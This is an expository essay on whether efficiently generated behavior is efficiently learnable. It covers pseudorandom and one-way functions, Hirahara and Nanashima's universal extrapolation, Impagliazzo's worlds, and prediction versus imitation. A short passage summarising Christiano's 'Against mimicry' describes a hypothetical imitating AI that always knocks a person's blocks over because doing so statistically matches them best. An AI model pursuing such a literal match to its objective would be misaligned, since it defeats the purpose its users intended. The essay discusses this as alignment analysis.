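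A learner that chooses its inputs can partly predict even some functions that look random on random inputs. Bogdanov and Rosen discuss an encryption design that splits its input into halves x and y. The first half of its output is x ⊕ F(y), where F is a secret random-looking function and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. A learner that sees the output for one pair (x, y) can work out F(y), and can then predict the first half of the output for any other input with the same y. If each half has 64 bits, a million random inputs will almost certainly contain no two with the same y, so a learner that only sees random inputs will almost certainly be unable to use this method, while one that chooses its inputs needs only one query.

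The tree has no such weakness, because the definition of a pseudorandom function lets the distinguisher choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose an observer asks the 3-bit tree for its full answers to 010 and 011. The two leaves have the same parent b, so the answers are G₀(b) and G₁(b), the two halves of one output of the generator. To a fast observer, they look like two unrelated random strings, and they don't help it predict the tree's other answers.

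Goldreich and colleagues express this as an examination. The learner can query the function as often as polynomial time allows, then chooses an exam question it has not already asked. It receives the correct answer and a random string of the same length, in random order. It cannot pick out the correct answer with probability noticeably above ½, so it cannot reliably compute the answer either. Goldreich and colleagues also prove the converse, that a function family is pseudorandom if every fast learner fails this examination.

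A learner that can choose its own questions would succeed if it also had a fast test that tells random strings from the complete answer tables of functions with small circuits. *Learning with distributional inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021) shows that it could then learn all polynomial-size circuits, whatever efficient sampler supplies the situations. The learner would first learn how Alice's answers depend on the sampler's random bits, then work backward from each new situation to bits that could have produced it. But the same test could be used to invert every one-way function, so it cannot exist if the tree is secure.

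### What the counterexample refutes

A sampler for these data picks a random input x, computes f_s(x) with its hidden key s and outputs the pair (x, f_s(x)). The sampler is efficient, and a short, fast program represents the rule exactly. If pseudorandom functions exist, however, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance across the possible keys. In that case, neither efficient production nor efficient representation guarantees efficient learning. Kearns and others showed in 1994 that the same functions also defeat learners that must generate new data.

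This counterexample refutes the claim that all efficiently produced data can be learned efficiently. No efficient learner could succeed with every rule that a device of the brain's size could carry out, but the construction leaves open whether the rules people actually follow are hard to learn.

The counterexample also depends on details that need not hold for a person, even one whose brain could compute the tree. If the observer knew all but 30 bits of the key, a machine that tested 10¹⁸ candidates per second could try the remaining billion or so in about a nanosecond. If Alice were asked the same thousand questions repeatedly, a learner could memorize her answers. If the keyed function decided only 2 percent of her answers and the rest followed an easy rule, a learner that guessed on the hard questions would still be right about 99 percent of the time. A hidden key would make human behavior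 hard to predict in this way only if it varied unpredictably from person to person and affected a substantial share of what people do in unfamiliar situations.

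## The exact condition: whether one-way functions exist

If one-way functions exist, the tree construction gives an efficient source that no efficient learner can predict. Conversely, if they don't exist, an efficient learner can predict every efficient source for all but a small share of the secrets the source might have. All efficiently produced data are therefore learnable in this sense exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

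*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) lists pseudorandom generators, digital signatures and private-key encryption among the tools that exist exactly when one-way functions do. Anyone who holds that every efficient source is learnable must therefore also hold that efficient attackers can break all of these.

### The equivalence

To invert a fast-to-compute function f, an algorithm receives f(x) for a random x and must find any input x′ with f(x′) = f(x). The function is one-way if, for every efficient algorithm and every polynomial p, the probability of success is below 1/p(n) at all sufficiently large input lengths n. For an infinitely-often one-way function, this bound only has to hold at infinitely many lengths for each algorithm and polynomial, so an algorithm may succeed at other lengths.

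Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- No infinitely-often one-way function exists.
- An efficient learner can predict every efficient source, including sources whose hidden state changes over time.
- An efficient learner that sees independent samples from an unknown efficient source can build a sampler with nearly the same output.
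- An efficient learner can do agnostic learning for the class of all functions, as long as an efficient sampler produces the labeled examples.
- An efficient learner that chooses its own questions can predict small circuits slightly better than chance when the test questions are uniformly random.

All the statements about learning are averages. An efficient process picks the secret, and the learner may fail for a small share of secrets.

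If one-way functions exist, the tree prevents a learner from doing even slightly better than chance on uniformly random questions. A learner that succeeds at this task therefore shows that one-way functions don't exist. Without them, all the seemingly harder tasks are feasible too, including predicting an unknown source that keeps changing.

The statement about agnostic learning covers even functions that no computer can compute, because the learner only has to do well on pairs that an efficient sampler produces. Without one-way functions, the examiner in the earlier analogy no longer gains an advantage by making up questions and answers together, and the examinee can answer most of the questions.

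### From fixed rules to changing states

The idea goes back to Impagliazzo and Levin, who suggested in 1990 that if one-way functions don't exist, a single fast algorithm could continue the data from any efficient source. They called this idea universal extrapolation but gave neither the algorithm nor a proof.

Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved a result of this kind in 1993 for a version of PAC learning. In their setting, one efficient sampler picks the rule and another independently picks the questions. If no one-way functions exist, an efficient learner succeeds with most rules. The independence requirement excludes an experimenter who chooses questions with a particular person in mind. Their learner must also output a hypothesis from the same class as the rule. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that if the questions could depend on the rule, such a learner would solve typical NP problems,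 so they let the hypothesis take any form.

Naor and Rothblum (2006) introduced a model of sources that change as they produce data, which suits brains better. An efficient process first draws the initial state s₀, here Alice's brain at the start of the experiment. In each round, a fast procedure takes her current state and some fresh random bits, and returns an observation and a new state. The learner sees the observations but never the states. It must then give a distribution for the next observation that is within ε of the true one, given s₀ and everything observed so far, meaning that the two probabilities of any event differ by at most ε. The learner is compared with someone who knows Alice's initial brain completely and has unlimited time to compute, but cannot foresee random events inside it.

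No learner can meet this standard in every round. Suppose Alice answers at random 99 times and then recites a password stored in her memory. Her hundredth answer is certain given s₀, but nothing in the earlier answers reveals it. Naor and Rothblum's learner avoids such rounds by choosing when to predict. To choose, it uses the exact programs that draw the initial state and run the source, and Naor and Rothblum believed that any learner would need to know them.

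Hirahara and Nanashima show that the learner does not need to know either program. Their learner picks a round at random from a sufficiently long run and succeeds in most rounds. This is an important improvement when the data comes from people, because nobody has a program for the human brain.

### Predicting with random programs

Universal extrapolation builds on Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference from 1964, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Solomonoff's own predictor is uncomputable, so Hirahara and Nanashima use a version with a time limit. Let U be a universal machine, which can run any program. Give it t random bits as its program, and let it run for t steps. The probability that it outputs the string x is

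Qᵗ(x) = Pr_{r∼{0,1}ᵗ}[ Uᵗ(r) = x ].

Qᵗ is called the time-bounded universal distribution. The extrapolator predicts the next observation as if a random program had produced the data so far.

The method works for Alice even though she is not a random program. Suppose a d-bit program describes her source D, including her initial state, and t is large enough for the program to run.

1. With probability at least 2^(−O(d)), the random bits begin with this program, and the rest then serve as the source's own random bits. So for every sequence of observations y₁, …, y_m,

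   Qᵗ(y₁, …, y_m) ≥ 2^(−O(d)) · D(y₁, …, y_m).

Hirahara and Nanashima call this domination.
2. The logarithm of D/Qᵗ is therefore at most O(d). Its average over sequences from the true source is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.
3. The divergence for the whole sequence is at most O(d) and is the sum of the divergences for the single rounds, so the average per round is at most O(d)/m.
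4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a random round has a divergence above ε² is at most O(d)/(mε²). This is at most δ if m is of order d/(ε²δ).
5. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most ε² means that the two distributions are within ε of each other.

To illustrate the bound, suppose Alice's answers follow entirely from a 128-bit secret, and the extrapolator gives her whole sequence of answers a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁸. Each time it gives her actual answer a probability of only ½, the probability of the sequence so far halves. This can happen at most 128 times, however long the experiment lasts, because a 129th halving would bring the probability below 2⁻¹²⁸.

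For an initial state of s bits, the number of observations is O(s/(ε²δ)). With s = 128 and ε = δ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is

128 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 128,000.

At one answer every two seconds, Alice would need about three days. Naor and Rothblum's earlier bound, O(s/(ε⁴δ²)), gives 128 million answers, which would take her about eight years.

These figures leave out constant factors. If Qᵗ dominated the source by exactly 2⁻¹²⁸, the five steps would give about 44,000 observations. But the rest of the source's program also counts toward d, and another 10,000 bits would raise the number to 3.5 million. For a brain of 10¹⁵ bits, s/(ε²δ) is 10¹⁸, roughly the number of answers a person could give in 800 million lifetimes without sleeping. So if one-way functions didn't exist, the computational obstacle would disappear, but the general guarantee would still require far more data than one person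 can supply.

### Making the prediction fast

Computing the prediction directly requires running all 2ᵗ possible programs and keeping those whose output begins with the observed data. If no one-way functions exist, there is a faster method.

Consider the function that takes a program r and a length ℓ, runs U on r for t steps, and returns the first ℓ bits of the output. It is fast to compute, so if no one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can invert it. The extrapolator needs to choose nearly uniformly among all the programs that fit, but an ordinary inversion algorithm might always return the same unusual program. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that this stronger kind of inversion is also feasible under the same assumption.

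The extrapolator then works in three steps.

1. It gives the inverter everything observed so far.
2. The inverter returns a random program whose output begins with these observations.
3. The extrapolator runs the program again and reads off what comes next.

The result has nearly the same distribution as the next observation under Qᵗ. This distribution is close to the true distribution for Alice in most rounds, by the bound above.

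Imitating Alice this way does not always give the best guess about her. If she says yes with probability ⅔, independently each time, a perfect imitation also says yes two-thirds of the time and matches her answer with probability (⅔)² + (⅓)² = 5/9, while always guessing "yes" is right with probability ⅔. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore run the extrapolator many times on the same data and take the most common answer. They show with a more careful analysis that their agnostic learner needs only O(s/ε²) examples for a fixed confidence level, and they prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For s = 128 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 12,800 examples before constant factors.

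### Why the guarantee is an average

The inverter may fail on a small fraction of the outputs of random programs. Alice's answers do not come from a random program, and if her secret has 128 bits, a particular sequence of answers may be 2¹²⁸ times as likely from her as from Qᵗ. All her typical sequences could therefore be among the outputs on which the inverter fails.

This cannot happen for most secrets if an efficient process generates them. The procedure that draws a secret and then produces the answers has a short program, because the program contains instructions for drawing a secret instead of the secret itself. The procedure's outputs are therefore at most a constant factor more likely than under Qᵗ, so the inverter rarely fails on them. The inverter may still fail for a few unusual secrets.

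Computational depth measures how unusual a secret is in this respect. The depth of a string x at time limit t is

cdᵗ(x) = −log₂ Qᵗ(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, however long it takes. A string of coin tosses has almost no depth, because the shortest program just contains the string and prints it quickly. A string of zeros has almost none either. A deep string has a short program, but the short programs for it are all slow. For example, the solutions to a simply described list of puzzles would be deep if finding them took an enormous search and nothing faster worked.

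Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. Hirahara and Nanashima show that if t is sufficiently larger than the process's running time, the probability that it produces a string with depth above k is at most 2^(−k + log₂ t + O(1)). With t = 10¹² steps, or about 2⁴⁰, the probability of a depth above 60 is at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor.

The learner works for every initial state, but its running time grows exponentially with the state's depth. For the shallow states that efficient processes usually produce, the running time is still polynomial. The number of observations it needs does not depend on depth. The guarantee therefore covers Alice if she is a typical person and the process that formed her brain was efficient. A brain containing the result of an extremely long computation might be an exception.

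Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the running time also depends exponentially on the depth of the source's program. That depth is a constant for any one source, but it could be huge, and prior knowledge of the source reduces the time only mildly. They also acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover worst-case corruption of the answers unless an efficient process chooses the corruption. They consider that restriction natural for anyone who accepts the strong form of the Church–Turing thesis.

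Removing the dependence on depth would be much harder. A learner that ran in polynomial time for every secret could break auxiliary-input one-way functions. These are families of functions with a public index, where each attacker only has to fail on some indices, which may be hard to find. Nobody knows how to rule out such functions, even assuming that typical NP problems are easy.

### Pessiland and its neighbors

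In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are and what cryptography is possible. Mathematicians do not know which one we live in. In one of these worlds, Pessiland, efficient samplers can generate hard NP problems, but one-way functions do not exist, so people cannot use the hard problems for encryption.

The two are not obviously the same, because cryptography needs hard problems that come with known solutions. Someone who computes f(x) from x already has a solution, x, to the problem of inverting f(x). In Pessiland, people can efficiently generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions.

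| World | NP problems | One-way functions | Learning from efficient sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy | None | Possible for every secret |
| Heuristica | Easy on average, hard in the worst case | None | Possible for every secret |
| Pessiland | Hard on average | None | Possible for most secrets |
| Minicrypt | Hard on average | Exist, without public-key encryption | Impossible for some sources |
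| Cryptomania | Hard on average | Exist, with public-key encryption | Impossible for some sources |

Learning works so well in Pessiland that Hirahara and Nanashima suggest the alternative name "Learnabilica". For example, weather forecasts there would be extremely precise, as long as an efficient process generates the weather.

The entry for Heuristica is based on a later paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), which assumes that NP problems are easy on average and constructs a learner that succeeds for every efficient source, including those with deep secrets. The learner splits the past observations into two parts, gives the earlier part to the random programs as free advice, and extrapolates the later part. This avoids the deep strings on which average-case algorithms can fail. The learner again needs O(s/(ε²δ)) observations, but its running time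 grows with t^(1/δ). For δ = 0.1 that is t¹⁰, which is polynomial but impractical.

The source of the questions matters in Heuristica too. Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) showed in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that if NP problems are easy on average, an efficient learner can learn all polynomial-size circuits when an efficient sampler supplies the questions. They also constructed an oracle such that, when all programs can consult it, NP problems are easy on average but small circuits are hard to learn from questions drawn uniformly from an arbitrary large set. Proof methods that work with any oracle therefore cannot extend the first result to all sources of questions.

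Most researchers would like to prove that Pessiland is not the real world, since cryptography could then rest on the average-case hardness of NP alone. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) reduces this to closing a gap between two versions of one learning problem. A learner sees labeled examples and must decide whether some fast program of length s predicts nearly all the labels, or whether no program even σ times as long does noticeably better than chance. The problem gets easier as σ grows.

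The critical value of σ depends on a number ℓ, roughly the length of the hint that a sampler needs to produce the examples. For σ slightly below ℓ (formally, ℓ^(1−o(1))), the problem is hard on average exactly when NP is. When σ is a sufficiently large constant times ℓ, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Closing the gap between these two values of σ would rule out Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima expect this to take new ideas, even though the gap looks small, because the hardness result behind the lower value is already close to the best possible under a standard conjecture.

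Nandakumar and colleagues compared how far fast programs can compress an infinite sequence of bits with how well fast betting strategies can predict its next bit. If one-way functions exist, some efficient source produces sequences that are highly compressible but almost impossible to bet on successfully. Conversely, if a source has a consistent gap of this kind, then infinitely-often one-way functions exist. So a short, fast description of behavior guarantees successful prediction only if one-way functions do not exist.

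### Do one-way functions exist?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, an attacker could take an output of a supposed one-way function and find a 128-bit input that produces it, one bit at a time. The attacker would ask whether some correct input begins with 1, then, depending on the answer, whether one begins with 11 or 01, and so on. Each question is an NP problem because a correct input is quick to check, so 128 fast answers would be enough.

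In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that it had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows that more than polynomially many additions and multiplications are needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The result does not establish that one-way functions exist, because those must be hard to invert on typical inputs, and for every kind of efficient algorithm.

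P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered the two proofs. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that one-way functions exist, because it would leave Heuristica and Pessiland possible, and neither has one-way functions.

The main evidence that one-way functions exist is that many people have tried and failed to invert particular candidates. AI systems made progress on some of these candidates in 2026. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, which underlie several new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack is far slower than earlier ones at the sizes in use, and that Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers.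 The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial, so a function based on these problems could still be one-way, even against quantum attackers.

A second discovery may be more serious. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they recommend moving to the new post-quantum standards, which they say do not share the weaknesses. Those standards replace public-key systems, not ciphers such as AES, so the weaknesses probably concern public-key cryptography.

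If factoring turned out to be easy, for example, Kearns and Valiant's hardness results for formulas and automata would lose one of the assumptions they rest on. But the tree works with any one-way function, so the general counterexample holds as long as at least one exists. Neither discovery in 2026 shows that one-way functions don't exist.

The equivalence is also limited to classical sources. Quantum sources might be hard to learn even without one-way functions. Gulati, Khurana and Tomer (2026), in *How Not to Build Microcrypt*, explain that pseudorandom quantum states may exist even if one-way functions do not. But they prove that several leading candidates imply one-way functions or hard NP problems, including one that its designers introduced to avoid one-way functions. Nobody has yet built pseudorandom unitaries, the quantum counterpart of pseudorandom functions, from a concrete assumption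 weaker than one-way functions. This possibility matters for Alice only if her brain uses quantum effects and those effects make her classical answers hard to predict.

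## Predicting, generating and passing as human are different tasks

If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can predict Alice's answers and can also build a sampler that imitates her. If they do exist, a learner may be able to do one of these without the other, so it matters what "learnable" means. The word can refer to four tasks:

- To predict Alice is to name her response to a new situation.
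- To evaluate her is to compute the probability of a given situation–behavior pair.
- To generate her behavior is to produce new pairs whose distribution is statistically close to hers, so that every event has nearly the same probability under both.
- To pass as Alice is to produce new pairs that no efficient judge can tell from hers.

The judge is a distinguisher that receives pairs from either Alice or the imitator and must decide which of them produced the pairs. A learner that can generate can also pass, because the judge's verdict is one of the events whose probabilities the learner approximately matches. If Alice follows a fixed rule and the situations are easy to sample, a learner that can predict can also generate, by sampling a situation and attaching its prediction. Neither implication holds in reverse.

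### Three sources that separate the tasks

Suppose Alice picks a new random 128-bit seed every day, runs a pseudorandom generator G on it and recites the 256-bit output. G can produce only a tiny fraction of all 256-bit strings, so someone who tosses 256 coins will almost never get a string Alice could have recited, and the two sources are statistically about as far apart as possible. Yet no efficient judge can tell them apart, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, so someone reciting coin tosses can pass as Alice. An efficient learner can't predict her next bit from the earlier ones better than chance. It also can't compute the probability that she recites a given string, because that would reveal whether G can produce the string and so distinguish her from the coin tosses. But if the learner knows G, it can generate strings as she does by running G on its own random seeds.

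In the second example, Alice answers random yes-or-no questions x with a keyed pseudorandom function f_k(x), and the key k never changes. An imitator that tosses a coin for each answer is wrong half the time, so its question-answer pairs are at a statistical distance of ½ from hers. No efficient learner can do noticeably better. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) proves a result of this kind for answers as long as the questions. A generator close to the source would often output correct pairs whose questions were not among its examples. With each such pair, it would answer a new exam question in the test that Goldreich and colleagues devised, which no efficient learner can pass.

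A judge without the key can't see that the coin tosses are wrong, because Alice's answers look like coin tosses too. A judge with the key notices quickly, since twenty tosses match twenty of Alice's answers only about once in a million times. The imitator can store its answers so that it stays consistent if a judge asks the same question twice.

Digital signatures remove the imitator's advantage because anyone can check them. Suppose Alice signs random 128-bit messages with a secret key and publishes another key for verifying her signatures. If the scheme is secure, an efficient attacker who has seen many signed messages still can't sign a new one. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio use this in *Learning from satisfying assignments* to show that no efficient learner can generate such data. Random 128-bit messages almost never repeat, so a sampler that closely matched Alice's output would almost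 always sign new ones. If a learner produced such a sampler, an attacker could run it and would probably get a valid signature on a new message.

An imitator couldn't pass as Alice by replaying her old messages either. Each message would pass the signature check, but a judge that requested about 1,200 messages from a stock of a million would see a repeat about half the time, whereas Alice would practically never repeat herself.

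Evaluating, on the other hand, is easy for a learner that has the public key. De and colleagues use schemes in which every message has exactly one valid signature, so a signed 128-bit message has probability 2⁻¹²⁸ if its signature is valid and zero otherwise. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gave an earlier example of a class that an efficient learner can evaluate but not generate.

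The table assumes that secure schemes of each type exist.

| Source | Predict | Evaluate | Generate | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom strings with fresh seeds | No | No | Yes, if the learner knows G | Yes, by tossing coins |
| Keyed answers to random questions | No | No | No | Yes, unless the judge has the key |
| Signed messages with a public checking key | No | Yes | No | No |

The obstacle that signatures create also appears in simple-looking classes. A signature check can be written as a long list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, if the variables include its intermediate results. A learner given labeled examples can efficiently learn to recognize which assignments satisfy such a list. But De and colleagues prove, under an assumption similar to the one behind RSA encryption, that it can't efficiently learn to produce new satisfying assignments.

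They also show that an efficient learner can succeed with some simpler rules. If Alice accepts a string whenever a weighted sum of its bits exceeds a threshold, the learner can generate new accepted strings after seeing only random accepted ones. They compare this to learning a language, where the learner hears mostly correct sentences, which are a tiny fraction of all possible sounds, and must produce new correct ones.

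### Generating without knowing the probabilities

Kearns and colleagues introduced the distinction between evaluating and generating. In one of their examples, a source tosses hidden coins, and each output bit is 1 if at least one of the few coins connected to it lands heads. Computing the probability of a given output is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even with three coins per bit. But a learner can efficiently reconstruct which output bits share which coins, and so generate the data perfectly.

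The learner recovers the whole pattern of connections by comparing how often small groups of outputs are all 0. An output with three coins is 0 only if all three land tails, which has probability 1/8. Two such outputs are both 0 with probability 1/64 if they share no coins, but with probability 1/16 if they share two, because then only four different coins must land tails.

Another of their examples uses arithmetic with remainders. A source publishes a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and repeatedly tosses a biased coin that nobody else sees. On heads it outputs a random square modulo N, the remainder when some x² is divided by N. On tails it outputs a suitable nonsquare. Cryptographers assume that without the primes, no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. The learner therefore can't tell how any toss came out or estimate the bias.

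It can still reproduce the bias by multiplying one of its stored outputs by a fresh random square. The product is a square exactly when the stored output is. With N = 21, the squares that share no factor with 21 are 1, 4 and 16. Multiplying the square 16 by 4 gives 64, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 21, another square. Multiplying the nonsquare 5 by 4 gives 20, another nonsquare.

This learner has to keep its examples, and Kearns and colleagues conjectured that no efficient learner can replace them with a much shorter summary. If so, generating differs from Valiant's form of prediction, in which efficient learning always implies that the data can be compressed efficiently. Naor showed that some distributions require hypotheses whose size grows in proportion to the accuracy, rather than just its logarithm.

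### Learning to appreciate and learning to create

Xiao calls predicting someone's taste in music "learning to appreciate" and composing in someone's style "learning to create". An algorithm that learns to create should imitate either Beethoven or John Lennon, depending on whose music it receives. Xiao proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn to create for every source that small circuits can sample, then an efficient algorithm can also learn to appreciate, provided an efficient sampler produces the pieces of music.

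1. Give the creating algorithm pieces labeled with Alice's verdicts. It returns a circuit C that turns random bits into new labeled pieces.
2. The same algorithm could generate the pairs (x, f_k(x)), which would break every pseudorandom function. Since this also breaks one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert C.
3. To predict Alice's verdict on a new piece, find random bits from which C would produce that piece, and read off the label that C attaches to it.

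The theorem concerns an algorithm that can learn to create for all small circuits. For particular classes, creating can be easier than appreciating, as in Xiao's example with squares modulo N. Each label marks whether a number is a square, and some of the examples reveal the digits of N. Once the learner knows N, it can make its own labeled pairs. With N = 21, it might square 5 to get 25, take the remainder 4 and label it "square". It can then negate 4 to get 17 modulo 21 and label that "not a square". Xiao chooses the prime factors of N so that this always works. If N has hundreds of digits, the learner can still produce such pairs easily, but nobody knows a fast way to label a number that someone else has chosen.

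In 2021, Sweke and colleagues conjectured that if a class of rules is hard to learn, its labeled pairs are also hard to generate. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (Chen, 2026) gives a counterexample in a setting where everyone can query a one-way function g that never maps two inputs to the same output (a one-way permutation). The secret is a string r. For half of the questions t, the label is the parity of the bits of t at the positions where r has a 1. For the other half, it is the same parity computed from g⁻¹(t), the input that g maps to t.

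The learner can find r from the easy half by solving linear equations. To generate a pair of the hard kind, it picks a random string s, computes t = g(s), and attaches the parity of s as the label. It never has to invert g, because it chose s before computing t. A learner that has to predict the label of a given t can't choose s first, and predicting well would let it invert g. Xiao's example is similar and needs no oracle, but a quantum computer could factor N and label the numbers. In Chen's example, prediction is hard for quantum learners too, if g resists quantum attacks.

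### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) applies the same asymmetry to language models. These models learn by assigning probabilities to the next word of existing text. Yudkowsky is responding to the argument that training on human text cannot give a model abilities beyond those of the writers, because the model would never need them.

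One example is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function scrambles a text of any length into a short string, and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The page's writer starts with the text, computes the hash and prints the hash first. A model that reads the page from left to right gets the hash first, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text. If the page listed the texts first, the model would only have to compute the hashes. The difficulty also depends on how much information the model already has about the texts. If it had a list of a billion common passwords that included all the texts, it could in principle hash each one and look for a match.

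A model that writes one word at a time by sampling from its own predictions has the same problem when producing such a page. It prints a plausible hash and then cannot find a text that matches it, so a judge that computes the text's hash will detect the mismatch. If the model can choose the text in private before it starts writing, it can produce the page as easily as a person can.

Prediction can be harder than imitation even when no cryptography is involved. Yudkowsky imagines someone who invents a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". Inventing the last word takes no effort, but giving it even a 20 percent probability in advance would take a remarkable understanding of the speaker. An imitator does not need to predict that word, since any nonsense word in the same style will do.

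The post also claims that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. A commenter objected that the two cannot be ranked, because human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and doing that perfectly would be just as open-ended. Yudkowsky agreed that comparing perfect performance on the two tasks would be wrong, and said the post argued only that imitating human text can require abilities that humans lack. The hash example supports this narrower claim, but it doesn't show that training will produce such abilities. If the hash function is secure, no feasible model can reverse it, however much training rewards doing so.

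### Fooling a limited set of judges

An imitator may only need to satisfy a certain kind of judge. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) shows that for any such set of judges, a fairly simple imitation exists, no matter how complicated the original is.

Let g(x) be the probability that Alice says yes to question x, and let h(x) be the imitator's probability. For each judge, let f(x) be how much more likely the judge is to accept a "yes" to question x than a "no". The judge's ability to tell Alice from the imitator is the average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) over the questions. The imitator succeeds if this average lies between −ε and ε for every judge in the set. A method called boosting finds such an h.

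1. Start with h(x) = ½ for every question.
2. Look for a judge for which the average is above ε or below −ε.
3. If the average is above ε, add εf to h. If it is below −ε, subtract εf. Cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until no judge in the set can tell the difference.

Each correction reduces the average of (g − h)² by at least ε². The average starts at no more than ¼, so the method needs at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. For ε = 0.05, that is 100, and the finished imitator is about 100 times as large as the largest judge it used. The calculation does not depend on Alice's complexity.

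The imitator is larger than the judges it fools, so a still larger judge might detect it. The search in the second step can also be very slow. A learner with a list of a million judges can try each one on the data in every round, but if the set contains every circuit up to a certain size, finding a useful judge is a hard learning problem. One of those circuits may contain Alice's key, and an imitator that fooled it would have to predict her answers. If none of the judges contains information about her key, the starting value of ½ already fools them.

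For each yes-or-no question, h is a single number, but for a 128-bit answer the same method would have to track 2¹²⁸ probabilities. Signatures show that no efficient learner can avoid this difficulty with long answers for every source.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2021) developed a related idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Their predictor assigns each individual a probability for a one-time event, such as recovery from an illness. It succeeds if no judge in a given set can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. At the lowest of four levels, the judge is given only the individual and the outcome. The higher levels add, in turn, the predicted probability, access to predictions about other individuals, and the predictor's code. Dwork and colleagues construct successful predictors at every level, but they prove lower bounds on the computation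 required at the more demanding levels.

### When exact imitation is impossible

When a learner can't reproduce all of a person's behavior, its closest approximation may be useless. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers an AI system that seems safe because it predicts what its user would do and does the same. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. Stacking them slowly never matches the person's behavior, while always knocking them over matches it 5 percent of the time, so by several standard measures the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

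In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person could help by doing the task in a way the machine can copy. The person and the machine try to imitate each other, while an evaluator tries to tell them apart. He proposes this for tasks where producing a good result is much harder than recognizing one. It works only if both can do the task in the same way, which would be impossible if, for example, the person could only walk and the machine could only crawl.

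*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game where human players sometimes collect a star but the machine can't learn to. The evaluator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human score in another way. Christiano concludes that imitating people is often harder than achieving their goals by other means.

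### Which task the question requires

Predicting Alice means working out what she will say tomorrow. The argument from the brain's limited resources is usually about prediction, so the keyed function is a counterexample to that argument.

Someone who claims that a machine can learn to behave like Alice needs only the weaker ability to pass as her. Hidden pseudorandomness does not prevent this if the judges know nothing about her key. Her sister, who shares many of her memories, might catch an imitator that fools a stranger. To refute the claim for strangers as well, a critic would have to find behavior that, like a digital signature, others can check but an efficient learner can't produce.

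Passing as some human being is even easier than passing as Alice in particular. If a stranger has never seen Alice's public key, a machine can generate its own key pair and sign messages with it. It can also choose its own key for a pseudorandom function and use it to answer questions consistently. Neither example prevents the machine from passing as human, although both still prevent it from predicting Alice. A proof that human-like AI is impossible would therefore have to show more than that individual people are unpredictable. Van Rooij and colleagues, who claim to have such a proof, require the machine to choose humanlike behavior more often than chance.

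## Could a brain contain a function that cannot be learned?

Pseudorandom functions, the keyed functions that no efficient learner can learn, run on reliable digital computers. Neurons are slow and noisy, and they have little time to finish a chain of operations before a person responds. If these limits prevented Alice's brain from computing any pseudorandom function, the counterexample would not apply to her.

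### A hundred steps

Neurons take milliseconds to respond to one another, yet people can recognize a face or understand a word in less than a second. Feldman and Ballard concluded in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that such fast responses involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain can still do a lot in that time because billions of neurons work at once. But the tree of Goldreich and colleagues is poorly suited to the brain, because it runs a generator 128 times in a row to answer a 128-bit question.

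Threshold circuits are a simple model of neurons under this limit. Each gate multiplies its input bits by fixed weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The gates form layers, one for each step. Real neurons also use feedback and the timing of their signals, so they can probably do more than the model allows.

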